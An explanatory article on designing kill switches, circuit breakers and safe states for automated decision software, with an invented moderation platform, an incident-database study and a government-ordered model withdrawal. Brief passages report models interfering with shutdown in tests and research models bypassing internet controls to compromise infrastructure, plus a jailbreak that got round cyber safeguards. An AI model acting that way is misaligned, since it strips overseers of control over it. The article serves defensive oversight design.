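# Kill switches and circuit breakers for automated decision systems: what to stop, who may stop it, and whether to keep the advice

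## What emergency controls for automated decisions are

Emergency controls for automated decisions let an organisation stop its own software from acting on people's accounts, payments, posts or claims when something has gone wrong. Banks, insurers, online platforms and public agencies let software hold transfers, refuse claims, remove posts and close accounts without a person approving each case. This saves a great deal of labour, but one fault can repeat thousands of times before anybody notices. Finding and repairing the fault may take days, so the organisation needs a way to stop the software in the meantime.

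An *automated decision system* is software whose output settles a case or changes something in the world, with or without a person's approval. Output that takes effect without a person's approval is an *action*, as when a fraud filter blocks a bank transfer on its own. Output that a person sees before deciding is *advice*, as when the filter recommends the block to a clerk. The same model can give the same account the same score in both cases.

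Most systems make several kinds of decision, and a fault in one kind is no reason to stop the rest. A *decision class* is a group of decisions that involve the same kind of action, would cause similar harm if wrong, and share one switch. Permanent bans would form one class and spam removals another. Each class is set to one of four *autonomy levels*.

| Autonomy level | What the software does | Who decides the case |
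| --- | --- | --- |
| Off | Produces no output | A person, unaided |
| Shadow | Produces outputs, which the organisation records but neither carries out nor shows to the people deciding | A person, unaided |
| Advice | Shows its output to a reviewer | A person who has seen the recommendation |
| Action | Carries out its own output | The software |

In shadow mode, the software runs but the people making the decisions don't see its outputs. Engineers can compare those outputs with what people decided to judge a repaired system before it affects anyone's account.

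A *kill switch* is a control that immediately stops a system, or part of it, whether a person or a rule triggers it. A kill switch that covers every decision class is a *global freeze*. A kill switch can also stop short of turning the software off. *Freezing the action* moves a class from action to advice, so people make the decisions but still see the software's recommendation. *Freezing the advice* moves the class to shadow or off, so people decide without the recommendation. In both cases, someone must decide beforehand what happens to the cases that keep arriving, which is called the *safe state* of the class. A suspicious payout might stay on hold, go through, or wait for a clerk, and each of these can cause harm.

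Two kinds of rule can stop automated decisions without human intervention. A *circuit breaker* halts activity when a fast signal such as rate, volume or loss passes a limit. *Demotion* moves a class of decisions to a lower autonomy level when its measured quality falls below a set floor. A system can count bans per minute almost immediately, but finding out whether the bans were right takes much longer, because somebody has to recheck a sample or wait for appeals. A circuit breaker therefore catches a sudden surge but misses a slow rise in errors, which demotion can catch, though late.

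Quality here mostly means precision or reversal rate. *Precision* is the share of the system's positive decisions, such as bans, that are correct. If 95 of 100 bans were right, precision is 95%. The *reversal rate* is the share of decisions that someone later overturns, and it needs a stated denominator. If a platform bans 1,000 accounts, 50 owners appeal and 10 win, the reversal rate is 1% of all decisions or 20% of appeals. A rule based on one figure will behave quite differently from a rule based on the other.

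### Where the devices come from

Kill switches come from machinery. Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, an emergency stop must halt the hazardous process as quickly as possible without creating additional risks, and it must work in every operating mode. Once pressed, it stays engaged until someone deliberately releases it, which permits a restart but does not trigger one. Manufacturers must treat the device as a backup to other safeguards, not a substitute for them, and need not fit one where it would not reduce the risk.

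Nearly all of this also applies to decision software. The condition about additional risks is the hardest to meet, because a switch that stops wrongful payment holds also stops justified ones.

Besides its electrical meaning, "circuit breaker" has two earlier uses that matter here. Stock and futures exchanges adopted coordinated trading halts under that name after the crash of October 1987, as Levitt, then chairman of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, told a Senate subcommittee in *Testimony of Arthur Levitt* (1998). Programmers use the term for code that wraps calls to another program and blocks further calls once failures reach a threshold. Fowler (2014), in *Circuit Breaker*, credits Michael Nygard's book *Release It* with popularising the pattern. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, use the term for an unrelated method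 of training language models so that their internal processing breaks off when a harmful answer begins.

Much of the public discussion of kill switches in 2026 concerns AI agents, programs that carry out tasks over many steps, and what to do if an operator loses control of one. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* describes the switch as a mechanism that shuts an agent down before it can do more damage, and warns that shutting down a model could disrupt critical services that depend on it. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that no single button can stop such systems, because the most powerful ones run across many computers, so companies build stops in layers. One product in the article, MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch, lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account. Giving each class of decision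 its own switch similarly lets an operator stop only what needs stopping. Ordinary decision software, such as a spam filter, is easier to control in one respect, because it does not try to prevent an operator from switching it off.

In *The Law of Stop*, law professor Perez (2026) concludes that a stop is an institution as much as a device. It needs the technical means, somebody with the authority to use them, and agreement on what evidence justifies using them and whose knowledge counts. Perez recounts an accident at Davis station in Somerville, Massachusetts, in February 2026, when a man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and none of them pressed the marked stop button. A transit employee eventually stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later.

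### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez tested this view on the AI Incident Database, the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative's public catalogue of reported harms and near harms involving AI. The May 2026 snapshot held 1,480 incidents dating from 2003 onwards. Perez used 80 of them to develop the coding rules and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, code the other 1,400, each without access to the other's answers. The models recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system (if anything did), and whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez dropped the 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

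Nothing stopped the system in 972 of the 1,213 cases (80.1%). Withdrawing a system after the harm is complete does not count as a stop, so the case of a security robot that ran into a small child in a shopping mall is classed as "no stop", even though the mall docked its robots within days.

Of the 241 incidents in which a system was stopped, companies or other private bodies withdrew it in 76, agencies or governments ordered a halt in 58, courts ordered one in 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut the system off in 34. A technical cutoff inside the system stopped it in real time in only 32. Kill switches in the wider sense defined above were probably used more often than that, since a manager's decision to switch off the company's own software would presumably count as a private withdrawal.

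Two language models coded the incidents. They agreed on whether AI was central in 91% of incidents, on what stopped the system in 80%, and on whether a stop was feasible in 60%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no better than chance), was 0.47, 0.46 and 0.32 respectively. Kappa runs low when most cases fall into one category, as they do here, but 0.32 is still weak. Perez also rechecked 24 of the harder and higher-stakes incidents on which the models had agreed, and changed the coding in five.

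The 80% figure still holds up reasonably well. Cases that remained in dispute were counted as having a stop, and counting them as having no stop instead raises the no-stop share to about 86%. Among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically throughout, the share is 82.6%.

The findings on feasibility are less reliable, but they are also the ones people are most likely to quote. Perez classed no incident as impossible to stop. In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, someone had a stop available and did not use it. In the other 632, a stop was possible but absent. Of these, 506 lacked the legal or institutional authority to compel or carry out a stop that was technically available, and 126 lacked the technical means. Among the 632, authority was what was missing in 92% of the economic harms but only 20% of the physical ones. It was also what was missing in 87% of cases with non-agentic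 systems but only 14% of those with agentic systems, which pursue an objective over several steps with limited supervision.

One coding rule accounts for much of the total of 506 legal gaps. It automatically counted harms from AI-generated content spread through platforms, especially deepfakes, as legal gaps, and Claude cited it in its stated reasons for 331 of the 506 cases. The total is therefore weak evidence about software that bans accounts or holds payouts.

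In 273 of the 972 incidents, the two models disagreed about whether a stop was available, or only possible, when an operator could have shut down its own system but had no legal duty to do so. This disagreement is more relevant to that kind of software, because an organisation that runs its own decision software is usually in this position. It can shut the system down without a court order, but it may well lack a named person who is allowed to do so and an agreed signal for when to do it.

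The database contains only reported incidents, and nobody knows what share of all AI incidents these are. It is unlikely to include cases where a stop worked and averted the harm, so the 80% is not a failure rate for kill switches. The entries also lean towards recent events (the median incident date is in 2024) and visible ones. A deepfake of a politician is more likely to make the news than a filter that wrongly holds a few hundred sellers' payouts for a week.

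### An example platform, and one case passing through it

Public records contain so little about ordinary decision software that the numbers here come from an invented platform. It handles 10,000 cases of suspected abuse a day in three decision classes, all at the autonomy level *action*. Even at this level, the software acts alone on only 90% of the cases in each class and passes the rest to 20 human reviewers.

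| Decision class | Cases a day | Software acts alone | Reviewers decide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spam removals | 6,000 | 5,400 | 600 |
| Payout holds | 3,000 | 2,700 | 300 |
| Permanent bans | 1,000 | 900 | 100 |
| All classes | 10,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 |

In one of the 1,000 ban cases, a buyer reports a seller for taking money for concert tickets that never arrived. The platform gathers the report, the age of the account and its payment history into a case file, which is the model's input. An operator can stop the process here by closing the feed and sending new cases straight to people. This makes sense when the data are wrong, for instance when a broken feed lists every account as one day old. But the model then produces nothing, so there is no shadow record to use in judging a repair.

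The model then estimates how likely the account is to be fraudulent and gives it a score from 0 to 1, say 0.97. Engineers can switch the model off or restore the previous version, though restoring it helps only if the new version introduced the fault.

The next control is the threshold. The system issues a ban if the score is above 0.95 and otherwise sends the case to a reviewer. Raising the threshold above 1 sends every case to a reviewer. Raising it slightly limits automatic bans to the highest scores, which is sensible if the model has become a little less reliable but useless if it has started to give every account 0.99.

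At execution, a separate piece of software logs the seller out, takes down the listings and closes the account. Blocking this step stops the ban whatever went wrong earlier, and it leaves the model running, so reviewers can still see its scores as advice or the platform can just record them. For most faults this looks like the best place for the switch. However, ban commands that the system issued a moment earlier may still be waiting in a queue, and a switch that doesn't also block the queue will let them through. The European Union's rules for machines that work together address the same problem by requiring that stop controls can also stop related equipment if its continued operation could be dangerous.

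The remaining control is correction, in which the seller appeals, a reviewer finds that the tickets did arrive, and the platform reopens the account. This reverses one ban but doesn't recover the lost sales or prevent the next wrongful ban. Perez suggests making correction more effective by requiring a delay between an instruction and its irreversible effect, as when a deleted file stays recoverable for a time. If the platform keeps the seller's listings and customer records for thirty days after a ban, a stop that comes a day late still saves most of what the seller had.

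Unless cases are left to wait or go through undecided, each of these stops moves work to the 20 reviewers. A reviewer decides 100 cases a day unaided and 150 with the software's advice. The 150 figure is an assumption, and real advice might speed reviewers up by more, by less or not at all. At these rates the team can decide 2,000 cases a day without advice and 3,000 with it, and its ordinary load is 1,000. A global freeze would send them 10,000 cases a day. Freezing the action on permanent bans alone would send them 1,900, which they could clear even without advice.

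## Dividing decisions into classes and choosing a safe state for each

An operator can freeze bans alone only if bans have their own switch, so the platform has to decide in advance which switch controls which decisions. That choice depends on the kind of action, the harm if the action is wrong, how far the platform can undo it, how many such decisions there are, and whom they affect.

Operators can divide decisions roughly by the kind of action, because removals, holds and bans usually run through different pieces of execution software, and each piece can have its own switch. They can divide some of these groups further by how much harm a mistake would do. A wrongful hold on a $20 payout is a nuisance, but one on $20,000 may leave a small business unable to pay its staff. They can also separate actions by how reversible they are. A 24-hour suspension and a permanent ban both lock a seller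 out, but a mistaken suspension ends by itself even if nobody notices the mistake.

Volume matters because errors in a small class are hard to see when it is combined with a large one. Suppose the platform put its 5,400 automatic removals and 900 automatic bans a day into one class. If the share of wrongful bans rose from 5% to 20%, there would be 135 more wrongful bans a day, but the combined error rate would rise by only about two percentage points. A single error rate for all sellers would also obscure errors concentrated in one group, such as sellers whose identity documents use an unfamiliar script.

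Each extra class needs its own switch, tests and plan for waiting cases, and makes it harder for an operator woken at night to find the right switch quickly. A workable rule is to separate two groups of decisions only if somebody might want to stop one and keep the other running, or if their waiting cases need different treatment. By that rule, small and large payout holds should have separate switches, although the example keeps them together for simplicity.

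### Faults that cross class boundaries

A class switch contains a fault only if the fault is confined to that class. Suppose all three of the platform's classes depend on the broken feed that lists every account as one day old. The model may then ban established sellers, hold their payouts and delete their posts. If an operator notices the bans and freezes only those, about 8,100 automatic actions a day will still run on the same bad data. The platform therefore also needs switches that can stop decisions in several classes at once.

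| Fault | Why freezing bans is not enough | Control that covers it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A new model version gives bad scores | The same version may score posts and payouts | By model version: restore the previous one everywhere |
| A data feed breaks | Every class that uses the feed gets the same wrong facts | By data source: close the feed and send the cases that need it to people |
| Someone types a threshold of 0.59 instead of 0.95 | One file may hold the thresholds for every class | By threshold file: restore the last checked copy |
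| The model misreads one group's documents | The same people may also lose posts and payouts | By customer group: send that group's cases to people |
| An intruder steals a credential, the digital key that authorises commands | The intruder can send commands without going through the model | By credential: revoke it |

These controls are useful only if the platform records which model version, feed, threshold file and credential were used for each decision. An operator can then look for what a batch of wrongful bans has in common.

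Until someone has found the cause, any choice of scope is partly a guess. A narrow stop may miss the fault, but a wide one interrupts thousands of sound decisions, and operators who know this are likely to wait until they feel sure. The choice should also depend on how long the diagnosis will take. On the example platform, freezing all three classes for an hour interrupts about 375 automatic actions, while freezing bans alone interrupts about 38. If an hour's wait does little harm, it makes sense to stop everything first and release each class once engineers have cleared it. If the diagnosis will probably take a day, the wide freeze interrupts 9,000 actions, and starting narrow looks better unless early evidence suggests a shared cause.

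### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 Anthropic responded to a US government order with a much wider shutdown than the order required, because it could not separate the users the order covered from everyone else. The case differs from a platform freezing its own ban software, since the order came from outside and the system was a general-purpose AI model, but it is an unusually well-documented example of a switch with the wrong scope.

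Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they shared one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners for defensive security work.

Amazon researchers then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got round its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon took its report to the administration on the evening of Thursday 11 June, and at least five other companies also called officials. An official told Axios that hours of talks early on Friday failed to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic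 said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and offered no details of the threat.

The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It took effect immediately and barred all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. It ran some identity checks, but Gizmodo quotes one of its engineers as saying that they covered only a small subset of users and had nothing to do with these models. Anthropic therefore disabled both models for everyone.

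That evening, Willison (2026) ran a script that called Fable 5 about once a minute. His calls succeeded until 9:57 p.m. and failed at 9:59, with an error message recommending Opus 4.8, another Anthropic model. Fable 5 had stopped more than four and a half hours after the written order. Anthropic's other models kept working throughout, so the company could stop its service by model but not by nationality.

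The government's stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave this reason in a letter to Anthropic, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal bases in the letter. One is a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule that lets the department require an export licence where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence.

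Officials also objected to Anthropic's conduct. A senior official complains in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that the company did not take requests for a fix seriously enough. A White House official told Politico, according to IAPP, that export controls were "a last resort" after hours of begging the company to cooperate. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, head of the bureau that administers export controls, later told a House committee that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

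Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It said that other public models could find the same vulnerabilities, that nobody had shown it any harmful result, and that applying the same standard across the industry would halt nearly all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a transparent process set out in statute. A source close to the company told Fox Business that Anthropic had never refused to fix anything.

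The main factual dispute is whether the jailbreak gave users abilities they could not get elsewhere. Administration officials told Fox Business that it unlocked the stronger model's full cyber abilities. Anthropic later reported that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to it. As Perez notes, the government disclosed no specific national-security finding, so outsiders can examine only one side's evidence. The order's legal basis is also in doubt. The department had long held that remote access to software is not an export. Mayer Brown reports that an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has sued to overturn the order.

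Access returned in stages. On 26 June Lutnick exempted Mythos 5 for a list of organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the list at over 100 US companies and federal agencies. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

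By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. According to DW, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for later models and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls.

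Mythos 5 returned before Fable 5, although it had fewer safeguards. Its users were organisations that officials could approve by name, which was impossible for the members of the public who used Fable 5. A list of known customers therefore gave the two sides a usable scope, which nationality had not done.

Organisations could prepare more cheaply for the next order by making switches work with what they already record, such as the type of contract or the country of the account, than by collecting more information about users. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to evaluate whether they need controls for assessing users' nationality. For a public service with hundreds of millions of users, however, checking everyone's identity documents would be expensive and intrusive, and the next order might depend on some other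 attribute. Switches should also exempt the staff who repair the system. The June order locked out Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom were presumably needed for the repair.

### What current products can stop

Software vendors now sell switches with ready-made scopes, mostly for AI agents. MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch has the four scopes mentioned earlier. On the example platform, a request would roughly correspond to one ban decision, a session to all the work under way on one seller's case, an agent to the ban software, and an account (or "tenant") to everything. A separate MuleSoft announcement lists three options: pausing a session with its state intact, freezing one type of agent, and halting all agents.

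MuleSoft's setup guide, *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents*, describes a narrower control. After reviewing a flagged agent, an operator can quarantine it, which blocks it at every AI model gateway that has the customer-installed kill-switch policy. The agent may still get through any gateway that lacks the policy.

Microsoft's identity service offers something close to a switch for each class of decision. *Disable agent identities in your tenant* explains how to disable a single agent, disable a blueprint, or block every agent in the account from signing in. A blueprint is a template for creating many similar agents, and according to Microsoft, disabling it instantly shuts them all down. Microsoft explains elsewhere that the agents also use credentials stored on the blueprint. If spam and ban software were built from one blueprint, disabling it would therefore stop both, and a problem with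 its credentials could affect both.

Microsoft advises customers to run the account-wide block in report-only mode first, to see what it would affect. It also warns that when agent identities are unavailable, some of its products may use standard service accounts instead, without agent-specific tracking and controls. An account-wide block could then leave work running with less supervision than before. Disabling can be reversed, but Microsoft makes the deletion of a blueprint permanent after 30 days.

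Other products stop smaller units. ServiceNow's *Kill Switch in Now Assist AI Agents* (2026) describes a switch for a single trigger, the rule that starts an agent. By default, the switch only sends warning emails, and even its strictest setting doesn't disable the trigger until the third consecutive day of excessive activity. Administrators can also terminate one running job by hand, according to a community article on ServiceNow's site. In Help Net Security's *JetStream Security enables on-demand shutdown of compromised AI agents*, JetStream Security claims that its switch halts one compromised agent while all the others keep running.

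Almost all of these scopes are based on the software's identity rather than the kind of decision it makes. If one agent both removes spam and bans sellers, a switch for that agent cannot stop the bans without also stopping the spam removal. The platform can solve this by giving each decision class its own agent and credential. Snowflake's *Restricted Session Scope for agents* is an exception, since it limits what an agent may do with a company's data. In one example, an agent may read data across the whole account but write only to certain databases. Such a limit could stop an agent from acting while still letting it advise. All these descriptions come from the vendors and include no results from real incidents.

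### Choosing a safe state

Cases keep arriving after an operator has stopped a class of decisions. Most machines are safe once they stop, but withholding a payout can ruin a seller. Perez points out that the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to halt "in a safe state", but that rules of this kind rarely specify what a safe state is. The organisation has to define the safe state for each class, and it has four options.

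A stopped system can hold the case until somebody decides, which suits cases where delay does little harm and a wrong decision is hard to undo. It can let the case through, which makes sense if the possible abuse is mild and the platform can repair the damage afterwards. It can refuse, which is acceptable for requests that people can easily repeat, especially when there is an alternative, as when Anthropic's error message directed Fable 5 users to Opus 4.8. Or it can take a short, reversible measure, such as blocking a seller's new listings for three days, which is useful when both waiting and letting the case through would do serious harm. The measure should expire automatically so that a forgotten three-day limit doesn't become a permanent ban.

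Holding is an awkward safe state for the payout class, because a hold is the action the platform has just stopped. If a faulty model is holding honest sellers' money for a week, and the safe state is to keep holding every suspicious payout, the freeze changes nothing for those sellers. The safe state must be milder than the action, so here it is a 24-hour hold.

The safe state must also work without the part of the system that may be broken. The platform cannot apply it only to the 900 accounts a day that the software would have banned, because identifying them requires the score that may be faulty. The platform has to apply it to all 1,000 cases in the class.

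| Decision class | Harm if the action is wrong | Harm if abuse continues | What the platform can undo | Safe state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spam removals | A legitimate post disappears | Readers see junk | It can restore or remove a post at any time | Leave the post up, but do not recommend it or send notifications about it |
| Payout holds | An honest seller waits for money | A fraudster gets paid | It can lift a hold but rarely recovers a payment | Hold for 24 hours, then pay unless a reviewer objects |
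| Permanent bans | An honest seller loses a business | A fraudster finds more victims | It can reopen an account but cannot bring back lost sales or victims' money | Block new listings and orders for 72 hours |

A one-day global freeze is a good test of these choices. Suppose 12% of the cases in each class are innocent, and ignore any cases that reviewers clear the same day.

All 6,000 suspected spam posts stay up, including the 5,280 that are spam. That is unpleasant but tolerable for a day, since few people see the posts and the software can remove them once it is running again. Leaving posts up is not acceptable when they link to fake payment pages, because a reader who enters card details there cannot take them back. The platform should hide these posts until someone has checked them. Because they need a different safe state, they form a separate class under the earlier rule.

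In the payout class, 360 honest sellers get their money up to a day late. Letting everything through would have spared them the wait, but it would also have paid the other 2,640 suspicious claims, and most of that money could not be recovered. The 24-hour hold therefore narrowly passes the test. There are more payouts than the reviewers can clear, so when the first holds expire on the second day, the platform starts to make payouts that nobody has checked. Someone has to decide before then whether to extend the holds.

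The limit on accounts stops the 880 dishonest sellers from finding new buyers. The 120 honest sellers also lose a day of new business, but they keep their accounts, records and existing orders.

Two of these choices conflict, though each is defensible alone. The seller in the earlier example, whose buyer reported that concert tickets never arrived, cannot list anything new for 72 hours, but the hold on the ticket money ends after 24 hours. If the report is true, the fraudster gets paid on the second day while still under suspicion. This problem would not appear if only bans were frozen, because the payout software would still be holding such payments. In a global freeze, the hold on a suspected seller's payouts needs to last as long as the limit on the account.

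### Immediate and orderly stops

A stop can also interrupt the software halfway through an action. Machine designers have long faced the same problem, and IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately, and the machine comes to rest without control. A category 1 stop keeps the power on until the machine has come to rest under control, then cuts it. A category 2 stop also brings the machine to rest under control but leaves the power on. The standard allows only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop.

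In decision software, the equivalent of power is permission to act, such as the credential that lets the execution software close accounts. A category 0 stop revokes that credential immediately. A category 1 stop blocks new cases, brings unfinished ones to a sensible point and then revokes the credential. A category 2 stop leaves the credential in place and uses a setting to make the software wait. This may be enough for planned maintenance, but in an emergency a restart or a second bug might reset the setting, and the software would start closing accounts again.

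Some stops take effect later than they appear to. To stop an agent with Okta's identity software, an administrator must manually disable the agent's record, the linked application and the server that authorises it. The agent then cannot obtain new tokens, the temporary passes that let it use other systems, but its existing tokens remain valid until they expire unless the administrator also revokes them.

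An immediate cut can leave a case in a state that nobody intended. If the cut comes after the software has taken down a seller's listings but before it has closed the account, the seller has an open account with nothing for sale, and there may be no recorded ban to appeal. The execution software should record each step as soon as it is done, so that engineers can find and repair these cases.

An orderly stop avoids most of this, but it has to finish or undo work in progress as each case requires. MuleSoft's product offers a hard stop, which cuts off traffic to an agent instantly, and a soft stop, which lets work in progress finish. If the fault is in the decision to ban, finishing the work would carry out more wrongful bans, so the stop should undo half-finished bans instead. For payouts, the right choice depends on how far the transfer has gone. If the platform has deducted the money from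 the seller's balance but not yet instructed the bank, it can put the money back. Once the bank has sent the money, the platform should finish its own records so that it does not pay the seller twice.

The choice between the two kinds of stop depends mostly on how much faulty work is under way. On an ordinary day the platform issues fewer than 40 automatic bans an hour, so only one or two are likely to be in progress at any moment, and an orderly stop does little extra harm. During a surge, hundreds of ban commands may be in the queue, so it is better to cut the credential at once and repair the half-finished cases afterwards.

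## Building the switches and testing that they work

On a single computer, stopping the bans takes one command. The example platform probably runs its execution software on several servers, say ten, with a queue in front of them and a bank behind them. A stop has to reach all ten servers, deal with the commands in the queue, and still work when part of the platform is down.

### From the button to the last ban

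When an operator presses the button, only a small record changes at first. It holds the autonomy level of each decision class, whether a global freeze is on, and who made the last change, when and why. Triage Warden's *ADR-007*, a design document for a tool that responds automatically to security alerts, describes a similar record and notes a weakness in it. The tool keeps the record in memory, so a restart erases it and sets the switch back to inactive. Engineers often restart servers when something goes wrong, and with this design a restart during a freeze would start the bans again. The record should therefore be on disk, in a database separate from the one the decision software uses.

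Next, the record has to reach every server. Servers can fetch it every few seconds, or a central service can send it out whenever it changes. Sending is faster, but a server that is briefly disconnected may miss the message, so it makes sense to do both. Each change should get a version number, and every server should report which version it has, so that the operator can tell whether the change has reached them all. If only nine of ten servers report version 212, for example, the operator can deal with the tenth.

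Each server then checks the record before it acts, but it can easily check too early. Suppose the model scores the ticket seller at 10:00 and the ban command waits in the queue until 10:03. If the software checks the switch only when it scores a case, the seller is still banned even if an operator freezes bans at 10:01. Triage Warden checks its switch at four points, from when an alert arrives to when a response is executed. The early checks avoid unnecessary work, but only a check immediately before execution can stop the queued ban.

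```
function may_act(decision_class):
    switches = latest copy of the switch record
    if switches is missing, unreadable or over 30 seconds old:
        return NO
    if switches.global_freeze is ON:
        return NO
    if switches.level[decision_class] is not ACTION:
        return NO
    return YES

function execute(command):
    if may_act(command.decision_class) is YES:
        carry out the command and log it
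    else:
        cancel the command, log it,
        and put the case in its safe state
```

The global freeze overrides every class switch because the function returns NO before it checks the class. The freeze has its own field, so imposing or lifting it doesn't change the class levels. If someone freezes bans on Monday and someone else imposes and lifts a global freeze on Tuesday, bans stay frozen. A new class that nobody has added to the record has no level, so the system cannot take actions in that class.

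The software should call `may_act` before each step of a ban and undo the earlier steps if the answer changes partway through. A few milliseconds still pass between each check and its step, so an action will occasionally run just after a stop.

### When a server cannot read the switch

The `may_act` function stands between the software and somebody's account. If a server has no recent copy of the record, the function does not let the software act, so people keep their service when a control breaks. Two large operators adopted plans after their 2025 outages that seem to do the opposite but have the same result. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a recovery plan from a company whose network filters traffic for many websites, concludes that traffic should pass through when the company's bot detection fails. Google likewise plans to let requests through when its own policy check fails. These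 checks stand between customers and a service they use, so customers keep their service if traffic is let through.

If the switch database fails, all ten servers stop acting, causing an accidental global freeze that sends about 375 automatic decisions an hour to their safe states. The 30-second grace period in the pseudocode covers brief faults. A longer period would cover longer faults, but it would also let disconnected servers keep acting for longer after a real stop. If a faulty model were issuing 120 bans a minute and every server lost contact just before the stop, a 30-second grace period would allow up to 60 more bans, and a ten-minute period up to 1,200.

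The software must also distinguish a missing value from a real one. Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, reports that part of the network could not produce bot scores that day and gave all traffic a score of zero. Customers who had set Cloudflare to block bots would have turned away large numbers of real visitors. On the example platform, reading a missing ban threshold as 0 would likewise put nearly every account above it.

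### Queued work and credentials

The check catches queued commands one by one as the servers reach them, but the platform also has to decide what to do with them. Triage Warden leaves pending actions pending, and under its recovery procedure staff release the switch before reviewing those actions. That order is risky with 400 bans in the queue, because the servers might carry out all of them before anyone had read the first. The pseudocode cancels the commands instead, so each case needs a new decision. Programs that automatically retry failed commands must treat a cancelled ban as final, or they will put it back in the queue.

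Cancelling a command does not affect instructions that have already left the platform. An opinion article in Gulf News points out that stopping an AI agent may not cancel a payment instruction it has already sent to another system. The example platform therefore needs a current list of the instructions it has sent to the bank and a tested way to ask the bank to cancel one.

Credentials provide a second barrier in case the check has a bug or a forgotten program closes accounts without calling it. As with Okta's tokens, however, revocation may not end credentials already issued, so they should expire quickly. A security researcher quoted by IT Brew recommends time-limited credentials so that agents "don't operate in perpetuity". The execution software could hold a credential that lasts five minutes and receive a new one only while the switch allows bans. If every other safeguard failed during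 a surge of 120 bans a minute, at most 600 more bans would go through after the switch was turned off. However, if the service issuing the credentials were down for more than five minutes, all automatic bans would stop.

### Why the stop has to be outside the model

The switch would still work if the platform used a language model to decide on bans. If the model issued a ban during a freeze, `may_act` would return NO and the seller would keep the account. Adding a line to the prompt telling the model to ban nobody until further notice would be less reliable. The model would probably comply, but the rest of the prompt also affects its output, and might include a message from a fraudster claiming that the freeze is over.

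Some models have also interfered with shutdown in tests, so a control outside the model must be out of its reach too. According to Gulf News, OpenAI reported that during cybersecurity tests in July 2026 its models bypassed controls meant to keep them off the internet. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. These were research models with reduced safeguards. Unlike a spam filter, an agent that can run commands might do something similar, so it should have no permission to change the switch record, the execution software or its own credentials.

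The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on AI agents on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models took unauthorised actions. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the agency warned organisations not to rely solely on the safeguards built into a model or agent framework. Organisations should be able to halt an agent immediately, if necessary by restricting its network access and its communication with the infrastructure running the model. Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* quotes the advice that they should always be able to "pull the plug".

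An agent typically works in a loop, sending the model a description of its situation, receiving the next step and carrying it out. Cutting the connection to the model ends the loop, but a command the agent has already started can keep running. Cutting network access prevents that command from reaching other systems. Making both cuts at once is easier if the agent and the model run on separate infrastructure, which the NCSC also recommends where possible.

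Some of the advice applies equally to ordinary decision software. Each agent should have its own identity and short-lived credentials limited to its task, and a named person should be responsible for its operation. The NCSC also wants organisations to make it easy for outsiders to tell whose agent is contacting them, which would help the victim of a runaway agent find somebody who can stop it. The agency intends to replace the interim advice with formal guidance.

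### How switches have failed

Cloudflare and Google had three large outages in 2025 and published unusually precise accounts of them. In each case a fault spread faster than the staff could apply a remedy, though none involved software that bans people. The times in the table run from the first errors.

| | Google Cloud, 12 June | Cloudflare, 18 November | Cloudflare, 5 December |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
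| What spread | A policy with blank fields | An oversized data file | A kill-switch setting |
| Remedy ready | About 25 min | 2 h 56 min | 24 min |
| Remedy in place | Within 40 min | 3 h 2 min | 25 min |
| Full recovery | 2 h 40 min to 3 h | 5 h 38 min | 25 min |

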